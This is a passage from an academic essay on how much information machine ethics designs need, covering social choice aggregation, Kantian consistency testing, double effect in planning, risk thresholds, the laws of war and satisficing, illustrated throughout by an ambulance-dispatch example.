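A simpler argument shows the source of the problem. Suppose there is also an option Z, which gives the two people 9 and 1. The first person ranks the options X, Z, Y, and the second ranks them Y, X, Z. Suppose the machine has only these rankings, treats the two people alike, and compares any two options only by how each person ranks those two. X and Y must tie because each has one supporter, and so must Y and Z. For the overall ranking to be consistent, X and Z must then tie as well, even though both people prefer X to Z.

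Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when the machine knows how strongly each person feels but can't compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that strength of feeling can be expressed only by comparing three or more options, for instance by saying that someone prefers X to Y more strongly than X to Z. Arrow's third condition forbids using Z to decide between X and Y. Multiplying people's gains avoids the result by using a baseline for each person, which the machine must also know.

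Comparing welfare between people removes the impossibility, and comparing only levels of welfare is enough. If units of welfare are comparable and everyone is treated equally, the remaining rule is to add up everyone's welfare. If levels are comparable, everyone is treated equally and a mild requirement rules out favouring the better-off, the worst-off rule remains.

Some moral views require even more information. Roberts considers scores whose units and levels are both comparable but whose zero point and unit size are arbitrary. If a rule treats scores of 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 8 and 14, it must also treat them as exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18, because changing the zero point and unit size turns the first comparison into either of the others. The rule therefore can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows, or respond differently when everyone is destitute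 and when everyone is rich. Roberts also finds that a ranking can't combine welfare with other considerations unless levels of welfare are comparable, so a dispatch system needs comparable levels if it is meant to give the promise to A some weight of its own.

Arrow had excluded comparisons between people because he accepted the common view among economists that such comparisons have no meaning. Sen quotes Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen replies, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. He also points out that welfare need not mean a state of mind. A machine could compare people's health, their resources or their "capabilities", Sen's term for what people are able to do and be.

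### Scores from surveys, behaviour and health scales

Each source of a machine's scores supports some comparisons better than others. Surveys are weak evidence of people's levels of wellbeing, because people adapt to hardship. Sen describes a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health" while widowers complained of it often. People in the Indian states with the worst healthcare and education typically report the least illness, while people in Kerala, one of the best-served states, report some of the most. A machine that used such answers to find the worst-off could overlook the people it was meant to help. Adding up scores still ranks the options correctly if a person's answers are too high by the same amount under every option, but it can rank them wrongly if some people use the whole of a ten-point scale and others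 only the middle.

Behaviour reveals what a person prefers, and choices between gambles can show how strong one preference is relative to another. Neither shows how one person's gain compares with someone else's. Behaviour can also conflict with what people say. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. An autonomous vehicle that learned from her driving would travel quickly, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies in which the annual rates at which people discounted later gains and losses ran from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. He attributes much of this variation to differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

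Many health scales set death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone. The scores then have a common unit, but only because the designer has assumed that the step from death to full health is worth the same for each person, which no medical measurement could establish. Even if the scores were comparable, that wouldn't show that adding them is the right rule. Sen objects that if a disability makes someone get less welfare from each unit of income, maximising total welfare gives that person a smaller share of income.

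If a programmer tries to avoid these problems by rescaling each person's scores so that the worst option is 0 and the best is 1, the machine loses the information it needs to decide. In the example, X then gives 1 and 0 while Y gives 0 and 1, and all three rules produce a tie.

These comparisons can often be rough. Sen notes that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost, even if we can't put everyone's welfare on one exact scale. He calls this "partial comparability". In the example, adding the scores selects X unless a point is worth more than 4/3 as much for the second person as for the first. The worst-off rule selects Y unless the second person's scores are more than 4 points too low, and multiplying selects Y unless that person's baseline is more than 2.5 points too high. A designer can calculate such limits and check whether the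 data are accurate enough to stay within them.

### Who chooses the rule?

Baum and Slavkovik argue that choices about how to combine scores run through both machine ethics and AI alignment. They distinguish three tasks. "Value aggregation" combines the morally relevant features of an option, including the welfare of different people and different kinds of value, such as privacy and truth. "Choice aggregation" combines people's rankings of the options, and therefore runs into Arrow's theorem. "Uncertainty aggregation" combines verdicts across the situations the machine might be in and the moral theories that might be correct. For the last task, they define the overall value of an option *a* as

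U(*a*) = the sum, over every situation *c* and theory *v*, of Pr(*c*, *v*) × *v*(*a*, *c*)

Here Pr(*c*, *v*) is the probability that *c* is the actual situation and *v* the correct theory, and *v*(*a*, *c*) is the value that *v* assigns to *a* in *c*. This sum requires comparable units across theories, just as adding welfare requires comparable units across people. If one theory scores options from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 100, the second will usually decide the result unless its probability is very low.

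In their content moderation case, which options are permissible depends on the rule the system applies. They mark each option as favourable, neutral or unfavourable on three features of the "Napalm Girl" photograph: the child's nakedness, its place in the public domain and its historical importance. Censoring the post gets one favourable mark, and leaving it up gets two. If an option needs two favourable marks to be permissible, only leaving the post up qualifies. If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option may be permissible, because each has one.

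Even conditions that look neutral can favour one rule over another. Baum and Slavkovik propose a few minimal conditions for value aggregation, which they describe as widely accepted. One is that including another positive value must raise the overall result. Including a 3 alongside a 5 raises the total from 5 to 8 but lowers the worst score from 5 to 3, so adding satisfies the condition and the worst-off rule violates it. A designer who adopted the condition as a technical requirement would have rejected the worst-off rule without discussing it.

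Designers who have the machine follow the combined views of society still face such choices. Seth Baum argues that they can't "let the AI figure it out", because any process for deciding whose views count has to start with somebody's views. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote through elections in which only men voted. Counting how strongly people feel, as well as what they prefer, brings back the problem of comparable units. It is also difficult when people hold some values absolutely. If one person thinks that nobody may ever pollute heavily and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive, a machine could measure both views as infinitely strong. Capping their strength would resolve the conflict but misrepresent what both people believe.

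Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions shouldn't be made by combining people's views. A person who objects to nudity may want a phone that blocks such images, whatever most other users think. They connect this with Sen's condition of liberalism, which gives each individual the final say on certain matters. In a public system, a doctor or an elected representative might have a similar power to overrule the machine.

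A machine that distributes risk among road users or allocates scarce treatment has to balance people's interests somehow. Designers can therefore still combine scores, but the moral choices involved should affect how they do it. Fisher, List and colleagues, in *Engineering Moral Machines*, warn that a manufacturer may unintentionally impose one culture's morality on another. Baum and Slavkovik recommend stating the assumptions explicitly and keeping them open to challenge and revision. A designer could start by running several rules on the same scores. If Y gave the two people 9 and 5 instead of 6 and 5, all three rules would select it, and the designer would not have to choose between the rules.

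## Do machines that follow rules need less information?

A machine that keeps its promises doesn't have to weigh one person's gain against another's. In the ambulance case, a dispatch system whose only rule is to keep promises reads one entry in the call log and sends the ambulance to A, whereas the system that counted survivors needed six survival chances and the probability that B was in cardiac arrest.

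Following rules may save more information when a decision affects more people. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, argues that a consequentialist machine needs information about the state of the world before and after each act, and that the work increases as acts affect more people. A machine that judges the form of an act avoids this increase, because it represents an act the same way whether the act affects one person or a million.

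### Testing a principle for consistency

Kant's categorical imperative, in its best-known version, forbids acting on a maxim (a principle of action) that you could not also will everyone to follow. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggested that a machine could check the maxim of a proposed act for consistency and then classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The machine could also draw on subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. Powers warned that the test might be empty, since it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. He also thought that the reasoning might be non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion.

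Singh built a working version in Isabelle, a program that helps people to write and check formal proofs. It works as follows:

1. State the maxim as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. For example: "When short of money, falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get some easy cash."
2. Check that the circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal. "When eating breakfast, eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast" fails this check. Singh found that the logic became inconsistent if the test covered such maxims.
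3. Suppose that everyone follows the maxim whenever the circumstances hold.
4. Work out whether following the maxim would still achieve the goal.
5. If it would not, forbid the act.

The false promise fails at the fourth step, because lenders would stop lending to people who never repay.

This version follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a maxim fails if everyone adopting it would defeat its goal. On a rival reading, a maxim fails only if everyone adopting it would make the act impossible. That reading can't rule out a mother killing her crying children so she can sleep, since killing stays possible however many people do it. On Korsgaard's reading, a mother who wants to sleep must also want to be alive, and if all mothers acted this way, her own might have killed her in infancy. The test can therefore forbid more than the obvious contradictions Powers had in mind.

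Singh's system needs only a few facts to prove that lying is wrong. It uses a definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker knows is false and that achieves its goal only if somebody believes it. It also uses the assumption that if everyone told a particular falsehood, nobody would believe it. With the same assumption, the system permits jokes, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. A lie and a joke may have the same words, so a machine that applies this test has to know the speaker's goal.

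The assumption about trust is a prediction of how people would behave if a practice became universal, and other such predictions can be harder to make. Suppose the dispatch system tests the maxim "When another caller may be in greater danger, break a promise of an ambulance, in order to save lives." If every dispatcher followed it, callers would learn that a promised ambulance might not come. Some might then go to hospital by car, and if enough of them died on the way, the practice would cause more deaths than it prevented and the maxim would fail the test. If callers behaved no differently, the maxim would pass. The system no longer needs A's and B's chances of survival, but it needs a forecast of public behaviour, which may be harder to get.

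The machine also needs a good deal of knowledge before the test can begin, because a real situation has to be turned into a maxim, which Singh calls an open problem. In Singh's example, a man called John Doe adopts a maxim of lying for money that applies only to people with his name. The maxim passes the test, although his lie is just as wrong as anyone else's. To reject it, the machine would have to recognise that a person's name is morally irrelevant. Critics of Kant have claimed that the test forbids a man to marry a man, since sexual reproduction would stop if all men did so. Kantians reply that the maxim should begin "When I love a man" instead of "When I am a man". A machine could find the right wording only if it knew that people generally marry for love.

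### Recognising what a rule covers

A designer can avoid the problem of stating maxims by giving the machine a fixed list of rules, but the machine must still recognise when a rule applies. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* describes two cases of a man who has tickets to a big game. In the first, he vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. A record of their conversation would show whether he had promised. In the second, he definitely sent her a message agreeing to help, but he was in hospital at the time and under the influence of a strong painkiller. The record isn't enough here, because he also needs to know what makes a promise binding.

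Either problem could arise in the dispatch system. If the call handler told A "We'll get someone to you as soon as we can", the log contains every word, but it is unclear whether the service promised A this particular ambulance or any ambulance.

Consent raises similar difficulties. A surgeon's incision is treatment if the patient has agreed to it and assault if not, and the two look the same on camera. Patients can also withdraw consent, so the machine needs up-to-date information about their wishes as well as the form they signed.

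Exceptions to a rule add to the facts a system needs. Bench-Capon notes that the law is full of exceptions, including many to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches by the authorities. Suppose the promise to A lapses if A has recovered, if A has released the service from it, or if another caller's life is in more immediate danger. The system now needs three more facts, and only A can supply the first two, but A is no longer on the line.

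### Harm, means and side effects

Rules against harming people require a different kind of information, because harming someone means causing them to be worse off. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* gives exact definitions of several such rules for a planning program. The program starts with a description of the situation, the actions it can take, the events that will happen by themselves, and a goal. It also has a number for the moral value of each action and fact, which is negative for bad ones.

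The simplest principle they define permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself. To apply it, the program needs only the values of the actions. The principle of doing no harm is more demanding, because the program must list all the bad facts that are true at the end of the plan and work out whether leaving out some of its own actions would have prevented any of them. If so, the principle forbids the plan.

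A weaker principle allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. To tell the two apart, the program removes the harm from the effects of its actions, leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, and classifies the harm as a means if the plan would no longer reach the goal.

The doctrine of double effect, which has a long history in Catholic moral theology, combines several of these ideas. In the version by Lindner and colleagues, it permits a plan only if:

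- none of the actions is bad in itself;
- the goal includes something good;
- the goal includes nothing bad;
- no bad result is a means to the goal;
- the good in the final situation outweighs the bad.

They apply the principles to two well-known cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, which kills him. They give each survivor a value of 1 and each death a value of −1. In both cases, acting gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4.

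| Principle | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| No bad actions | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Best final result | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No harm as a means | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden |

A machine given only the information about who would live and who would die could not distinguish the two cases. They differ in their counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if something had been different. If the trolley had somehow not killed the man on the side track, the five would still have lived, whereas if the push had not put the large man on the track, the trolley would have hit the five. The machine needs a causal model of the situation to work this out.

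A program can't identify a means from the order of events alone. Lindner and colleagues imagine a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob followed by Alice. An earlier definition of a means, which relied on the order of actions, implied that Bob's wish for tea was a means to Alice getting hers. The counterfactual test gives the right answer, since Alice would have had her tea even if Bob hadn't wanted any. The test gets complicated when a fact has more than one cause. If a plan includes switching on a lamp and lighting a candle, removing either one leaves the room bright, so the program must also try removing both. But if a plan includes pressing a light switch twice, removing both presses changes nothing, while removing one leaves the light in a different state. The program therefore has to try removing every combination of actions, which makes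 the principle slow to check.

Double effect also requires information about intentions. Lindner and colleagues represent an agent's intention by the goal of its plan. A machine has this information when it evaluates its own plans, but to evaluate a person's actions it must infer the goal from that person's words and behaviour. The designer also has to supply the moral labels. In the footbridge case, pushing counts as bad in itself because the researchers gave it a value of −1.

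In the ambulance case, the do-no-harm principle doesn't determine whether A or B should get the first ambulance. Suppose the system sends it to B and A dies before the second arrives. Removing the dispatch to B from the plan would not have saved A, because the first ambulance would have stayed at its station. The same is true of B if the ambulance goes to A, so the principle permits both options.

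### How likely must a violation be?

The planning program can predict with certainty what each action will do, but most machines can't. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach considers what a prohibition could require of an agent that is unsure whether an act would violate it. If the agent must avoid any risk of a violation, it can do almost nothing, because nearly every act carries some. If it must avoid only acts that are certain to be violations, the prohibition rules out almost nothing. The remaining option is to set a threshold and let the agent act only if the probability of a violation falls below it.

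A threshold seems arbitrary. Tarsney asks why going to the game should be entirely innocent if the probability of having promised to help Petunia is 0.27, but strictly forbidden if it is 0.28.

Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a more technical objection. In their example, as Tarsney sets it out, two skiers are about to trigger separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The moral rule permits killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and either skier may be innocent because they may not realise what they are doing. Suppose the rule allows an act only if the probability of killing an innocent person is below 0.10, and each skier has an independent probability of 0.08 of being innocent. Shooting either skier is then acceptable. But the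 probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (0.92 × 0.92), or about 0.15, so shooting both is forbidden. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises the same kind of paradox against all theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others.

This problem is serious for machines because they make the same kind of decision many times. If each decision has a 1% risk of a violation, the probability of at least one violation in 100 independent decisions is about 63%. A designer who sets a threshold therefore needs to know how many decisions the machine will make, and must choose whether it applies to each decision or to all of them together.

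One reply is that each skier can object only to the risk that he himself is innocent, which is 0.08 whether or not the other skier is also shot. Tarsney's own reply is that duties apply to one choice at a time. A person should not tell a lie now even to avoid telling five lies later, so the combined risk of several choices does not matter. He admits that this has a strange result. If a single bullet could hit both skiers, the shooter may fire it only if he could also have shot them separately.

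Tarsney also argues that the threshold need not be arbitrary. Let *p* be the probability that the agent promised to help Petunia. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise is the best possible result and breaking one is the worst. If the agent made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. The table shows how likely each option is to produce a result at least as good as each of these levels.

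| Result at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Painting without having promised (5) | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| The game without having promised (20) | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Keeping a promise | *p* | 0 |

If *p* is 0.5 or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach some. Nothing then counts in favour of the game, so he ought to paint. This argument uses stochastic dominance, and it needs only a ranking of the results, not a figure for how bad it is to break a promise. But the threshold depends on other facts, and falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if his team has a one-in-three chance of losing, because a loss would make the game worse than painting.

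The argument's weakness is that it treats all prohibitions alike. A threshold of 0.5 may be reasonable for white lies, but a judge should not sentence a defendant who has a 0.49 probability of being innocent. Tarsney answers that stochastic dominance sets only a minimum standard and that other principles may demand more caution, but he accepts that deontologists will find this problem hard to solve.

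Lee-Stronach proves that a fixed limit on an act's own risk causes problems wherever the designer sets it. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and a machine must choose between an act with a 0.2 probability of violating a right and one with a 0.9 probability. The rule forbids both, although the first is clearly better if the acts are otherwise equally good. The machine has to compare the two to choose correctly. This removes part of the advantage Singh claimed for rules, because the machine can no longer judge each act by itself.

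*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) proposes doing without a separate threshold. It argues that people who believe one should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches can deal with risk using ordinary expected utility theory. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) gives an example in which saving a life is worth 10. Each further headache cured adds less value than the one before, with the total approaching 10 but never reaching it. Saving the life is therefore always better when the outcomes are certain.

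When outcomes are uncertain, the right choice depends on their probabilities. Suppose a donor can give $1,000 to a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life, or to one that is certain to cure some headaches. If saving a life has a value of 10 and curing the headaches has a value of about 5, the first donation has an expected value of 0.1, so the donor should give to the second charity. The first would be better if its chance of saving a life were above about 50%. This threshold follows from the values, so nobody has to choose it separately. If a life had infinite value, even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving one would outweigh curing the headaches.

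A machine that used this method would need a record of its past choices and a rule for when they count. Suppose the donor receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count towards the total, curing more is worth only about 0.001, and the money should go to the charity that might save a life. If they don't count, it should go to headaches again. Lee-Stronach doesn't think past choices should always count or never count. If they never counted, donating in instalments would seem to do more good than donating the same sum at once.

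### When should the promise to A give way?

In the ambulance case, suppose it is certain from the log that the service promised A this ambulance, but uncertain whether an exception applies. Suppose also that the system may break the promise only if B's probability of cardiac arrest is above a threshold. That probability is 0.4, so the system sends the ambulance to B if the threshold is 0.3 and to A if it is 0.5.

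A designer can work out how much value each threshold gives the promise. If *p* is the probability of cardiac arrest, sending the ambulance to B instead of A saves 0.50 × *p* − 0.10 more lives on average. This is 0.05 when *p* is 0.3 and 0.15 when *p* is 0.5, so a designer who chooses the higher threshold treats the promise as worth 0.15 expected lives, three times as much as one who chooses the lower. A system that counts only survivors gives the promise no value, so its threshold is 0.2.

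With its threshold fixed, the system needs only the log and one probability. But using so little information can cause mistakes. Suppose A is sicker than usual, and waiting would reduce A's chance of survival by 0.30 instead of 0.10. At a probability of 0.4, sending the ambulance to B would now save 0.10 fewer expected lives than sending it to A. The system with a threshold of 0.3 would still send it to B, which would also break a promise.

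Better evidence about B makes the choice of threshold less important. If callers identify B's condition correctly 90% of the time, the probability of cardiac arrest becomes about 0.86 after a report of cardiac arrest and about 0.07 after a report of a faint. All three thresholds then lead to the same decision after either report. If callers are right only 70% of the time, the probabilities are 0.61 and 0.22 respectively, and the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 still lead to the same decision.

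### Looking back from every possible result

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) combines prohibitions with uncertain outcomes in a different way, by turning an idea of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson into a program. The agent imagines each way a choice could turn out and asks whether, looking back, it could still defend the choice. For example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss the coin and lose, they can still defend the decision because it offered a good chance of something much better. Someone who took the apple has no such defence for passing up that chance.

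The program needs a list of options, the possible outcomes of each, the probability and value of each outcome, and a list of forbidden states, such as someone having been deceived. The probabilities can be rough. Kolker and colleagues let the user enter a word such as "probable", which stands for 75%, give or take 12 percentage points.

The program compares each outcome of one option with each outcome of the others. For a prohibition, an outcome counts against its option if it involves a violation that the other outcome avoids and its option made that violation more likely. For a consequentialist principle, an outcome counts against its option if it is worse than the other outcome and its option had a lower expected value. The program chooses an option with no outcomes that count against it. If every option has such an outcome, the program adds up the probabilities of each option's remaining,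 defensible outcomes and picks the option with the highest total.

Kolker and colleagues test the program on an automated university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the library's records show that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book. If the library recommends it, the student's chance of passing rises from 0.30 to 0.54, but there is a 0.05 chance that the other students will discover how the library used their data. If only passing matters, the program recommends the book. If discovery is five times as bad as passing is good, the expected value of recommending it is 0.54 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.29, compared with 0.30 for not recommending it, so the program does not recommend it.

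They then return to the first version, in which passing is the only value, and add misuse of personal data as a forbidden state. Every outcome of recommending the book now involves a violation, so none is defensible. If the library keeps quiet, the student has a 0.7 probability of failing, which counts against that option on consequentialist grounds. But keeping quiet also has a 0.3 probability of a defensible outcome, and recommending the book has none, so the program keeps quiet.

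The same method gives an unwelcome result in the ambulance case if the forbidden state is a broken promise. Every outcome of sending the ambulance to B breaks the promise, so that option scores 0. Sending it to A is defensible only if both patients live, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54. The program therefore chooses A, and would still do so if B's probability of cardiac arrest were 0.99, because A's score would then be 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, which is above 0.

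A designer could fix this by changing the rule so that it forbids breaking the promise only if B has merely fainted. Sending the ambulance to B is then defensible whenever B is in cardiac arrest, so it scores *p*, while sending it to A scores 0.90 × (1 − *p*). The program therefore does have a threshold, although nobody chose it. It sends the ambulance to B if *p* is above about 0.47, so at the original probability of 0.4 it still sends the ambulance to A.

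This approach doesn't reduce the information needed. The program needs the outcomes, probabilities and values that a consequentialist machine would use, as well as a list of prohibitions. It also can't find the possible outcomes itself, so somebody has to supply them.

### The law of armed conflict

Some rules require as much information as calculating consequences does. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and military targets from homes, schools and other civilian property. A uniform isn't enough to identify a lawful target, because a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack, while civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. A machine that detects a man with a rifle has to work out whether he is a fighter or a farmer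 guarding his animals, which depends on what he is doing and why.

The treaty also contains a rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Singh gives the example of a drone that could bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital, where shrapnel would probably hurt civilians. To apply the rule, the drone would need to know how many people are in the hospital, how far the shrapnel would travel and what destroying the factory would achieve. It would then have to weigh injuries against military advantage, although the two have no common unit. The treaty also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so the drone would need to know whether a smaller bomb or a different time of day would do less harm.

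In 2008 the roboticist Ronald Arkin described an "ethical governor", a component that would check a military robot's proposed use of force against the laws of war and block any attack that violated them. Kolker and colleagues suggest that their program could be added to an existing machine in a similar way. But a governor can't correct the information it receives, so if the robot's sensors misidentify a civilian as a combatant, the governor may allow the attack.

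The treaty uses a presumption to deal with some missing facts. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. This gives a machine an instruction even when it can't establish someone's status. However, the treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, so the designer of an autonomous weapon would still have to choose a threshold.

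## How much information does settling for a good-enough option save?

A machine that takes the first acceptable option doesn't need to know anything about the remaining ones. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed this way of choosing as an alternative to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows every option, what it will lead to and how it ranks against the others. A machine that chooses this way still has to predict the results of each option it examines. If acceptable options are hard to find, it can lower its aspiration level or look for new options.

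Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first of at least $15,000. The seller never learns what later buyers would have paid, and doesn't have to decide how much better $25,000 would be than $16,000.

Settling for a good-enough option can greatly reduce the information needed. Simon experimented with two chess positions from the middle of a game, where eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. He looked for a sequence that led to a clearly won position, instead of the best sequence, and had to examine fewer than 100. This works only if a player can recognise a clearly won position and if such positions are fairly common.

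The same is true of dispatching. If one in 50 of the 3.6 million ways to pair ten ambulances with ten callers is acceptable, a system that checks them in random order has to examine about 50 on average to find one. If only one is acceptable, it has to examine about 1.8 million on average.

Simon also allowed a separate minimum for each thing that matters, such as the salary and the climate when choosing a job, or the results for each member of a group. An option is satisfactory if it meets every minimum. A machine that works this way doesn't need to know whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. But somebody has to set the minimum for each person, and doing so may involve the same comparison.

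### Three levels for one ambulance

Suppose the dispatch system requires a minimum chance of survival for each patient and examines the options in the order of the calls, so it starts with the option of serving A first. B's chance of survival is 0.60 if A is served first, because B then survives only if the problem is a faint. If B is served first, B's chance is (0.4 × 0.50) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.80.

| Option | A's chance | B's chance | Level 0.60 | Level 0.75 | Level 0.85 |
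|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to A | 0.90 | 0.60 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Send to B | 0.80 | 0.80 | Not examined | Accept | Reject |

With the good-enough level set at 0.60, the system uses four of the seven figures that the survivor-counting system needed. Those four figures don't show that sending the ambulance to B would save 0.10 more lives on average. At 0.75, the system has to examine both options and saves almost no information.

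The system needs fewer figures at the lower level, but one of them must be very accurate. B's chance of survival exactly meets the level of 0.60, so the system would reject the option if the probability of cardiac arrest were 0.41 instead of 0.40. When the system counted survivors, any probability above 0.2 led to the same choice.

The order of search also matters. At 0.60 both options are acceptable, so the system would have sent the ambulance to B if it had examined B first. Examining the options in the order of the calls gives priority to the first caller, even though no rule gives people a claim for calling first.

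At 0.85 neither option is acceptable. The system could look for a third, such as borrowing an ambulance from a neighbouring service, which would require new information and more time, or it could lower the level. If it lowers the level in steps of 0.01, it will stop at 0.80 and send the ambulance to B, as the worst-off rule would. If it goes straight down to 0.60 and starts again, it will send the ambulance to A.

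The designer must also decide how to judge whether an option with uncertain outcomes is good enough. In Simon's 1953 draft of the article, an option could qualify if all its possible outcomes were good enough, if its expected value was good enough, or if its probability of falling short was small. Only the first test works without probabilities. It would reject both options here, since either patient might die whichever is served first.

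### Search costs and the right level

Some economists see satisficing as optimisation that takes account of the cost of searching. On this view, an agent should keep looking until the expected gain from examining one more option no longer exceeds the cost of examining it.

Suppose a dispatcher is calling hospitals for a patient whose chance of survival varies by hospital, spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. Each call causes a delay that lowers the patient's chance by 0.0125. If the best hospital so far offers 0.80, the next one has a 25% probability of being better, by 0.05 on average. The expected gain from another call is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, which equals the loss from the delay, so the dispatcher should accept any hospital that offers 0.80 or more. If each call lowered the patient's chance by 0.05, the threshold would be 0.70.

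Both the optimiser and the satisficer stop at the first hospital that reaches the level, but the optimiser must first know how harmful delay would be and how good the other hospitals are likely to be. Simon makes the same point about selling a house. The best price to hold out for on any day is the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting. To calculate it, the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without this information can start with a high price, watch what buyers offer and adjust the price.

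Simon accepted that if an agent knew the costs of searching, we could speak of an optimal amount of persistence. He denied that agents generally know them. Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, reports that Kenneth Arrow regarded bounded rationality, Simon's term for rational choice with limited knowledge and computing power, as optimisation under constraints. Simon once told Gigerenzer that he wanted to sue people who misused the concept in this way. (Gigerenzer himself uses "satisficing" more broadly, for any strategy that ignores information and needs little computation.)

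Whether a machine can set a level that counts as good enough depends on the records available. An emergency service that has measured the effects of delay and each hospital's results can calculate that level. A service without those figures would have to collect them, and deciding how much effort to put into that is another search problem in which the time and resources needed are unknown.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon said that decision makers can either find the best option in a simplified world or find a good-enough one in a more realistic world. The system that counts survivors takes the first approach, since it leaves out the promise to A and the patients' later health. A satisficing system could set a minimum standard for each of these without having to weigh them against one another.

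In the master's thesis *Deliberating in the world*, Koomen (2024) objects that Simon assumed efficiency was rational without explaining why. The objection is stronger in moral cases, where the agent who saves the effort may not be the person who suffers from a worse choice. If the dispatch system stops searching early, for example, the patient bears the risk.

Programmers may choose the level that counts as good enough without justifying it. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 study in which Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed 98 programs that computer science students had written for two economic problems. The students had unlimited computing power and were graded on performance, but none of them programmed the exact optimum. Independent judges found that about three-quarters of the programs dealt with the most urgent goals first, stopped at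 a satisfactory result and lowered their aims when necessary. This is evidence of how people design such programs, but it doesn't show how well the programs work. A level that is too high can also prevent a machine from settling on any option, as *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows for a learning program.

### May an agent reject an option it knows is better?

Simon's agent settles for a good-enough option because finding a better one takes knowledge or effort. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, a lecture from the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote argues more radically that people may rationally reject what is better for themselves in favour of what is good enough. The corresponding moral view, satisficing consequentialism, holds that an act is permissible if its results are good enough, even if the agent knows of a better act. It appeals mainly because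 it demands less of people than a duty always to do the most good.

Settling for a good-enough option doesn't necessarily require less information. Thomas Hurka's *Satisficing and Substantive Values* distinguishes two versions of this view and finds both in Slote's work. The absolute version sets a fixed threshold, and once a situation is above it, nobody has to improve it further. The comparative version requires an agent to make a reasonable percentage of the best possible improvement, so the agent has to know what that improvement would be. If 90% of the best result is enough, the dispatch system may send the ambulance to A, since 1.50 expected survivors is about 94% of 1.60, but it has to evaluate both options to find this out.

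The absolute version can save information if an early option reaches the threshold. If no option does, the theory usually requires the best available one, so the agent must compare them all.

The main objection to satisficing consequentialism is that it permits people to make things worse for no reason. Suppose a rescue team is about to save ten people, and eight survivors would count as good enough. The theory would permit an agent to stop the team from reaching two of them. The philosopher Tim Mulgan has argued that such theories even permit gratuitous murder.

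A defender could add a rule against harming people. This would forbid interfering with the rescue, but an agent who could save all ten by pressing one button would still be free to press another that saves eight.

Richard Chappell replies by setting the threshold on the burden an agent must bear instead of on the result. People must do as much good as they can without exceeding that threshold. It is then wrong to let two people die when saving them would be no harder, because letting them die does not reduce the agent's burden. *When Enough Is Not Enough* finds the existing versions of satisficing inadequate and proposes requiring a high enough ratio of good done to burden borne. Both proposals require information about burdens as well as results.

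These replies do little to justify a machine's choosing the worse of two known options. The dispatch system sacrifices no more by sending the ambulance to B than by sending it to A. There may be another reason to choose A, such as the promise, but the designer can include that in the evaluation. A designer who adopts satisficing only to save effort can also require the machine to choose the best option it has already examined, which takes no further information. This requirement would make no difference at a level of 0.60, because the system stops before it examines sending the ambulance to B.

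### AI designs that avoid maximising

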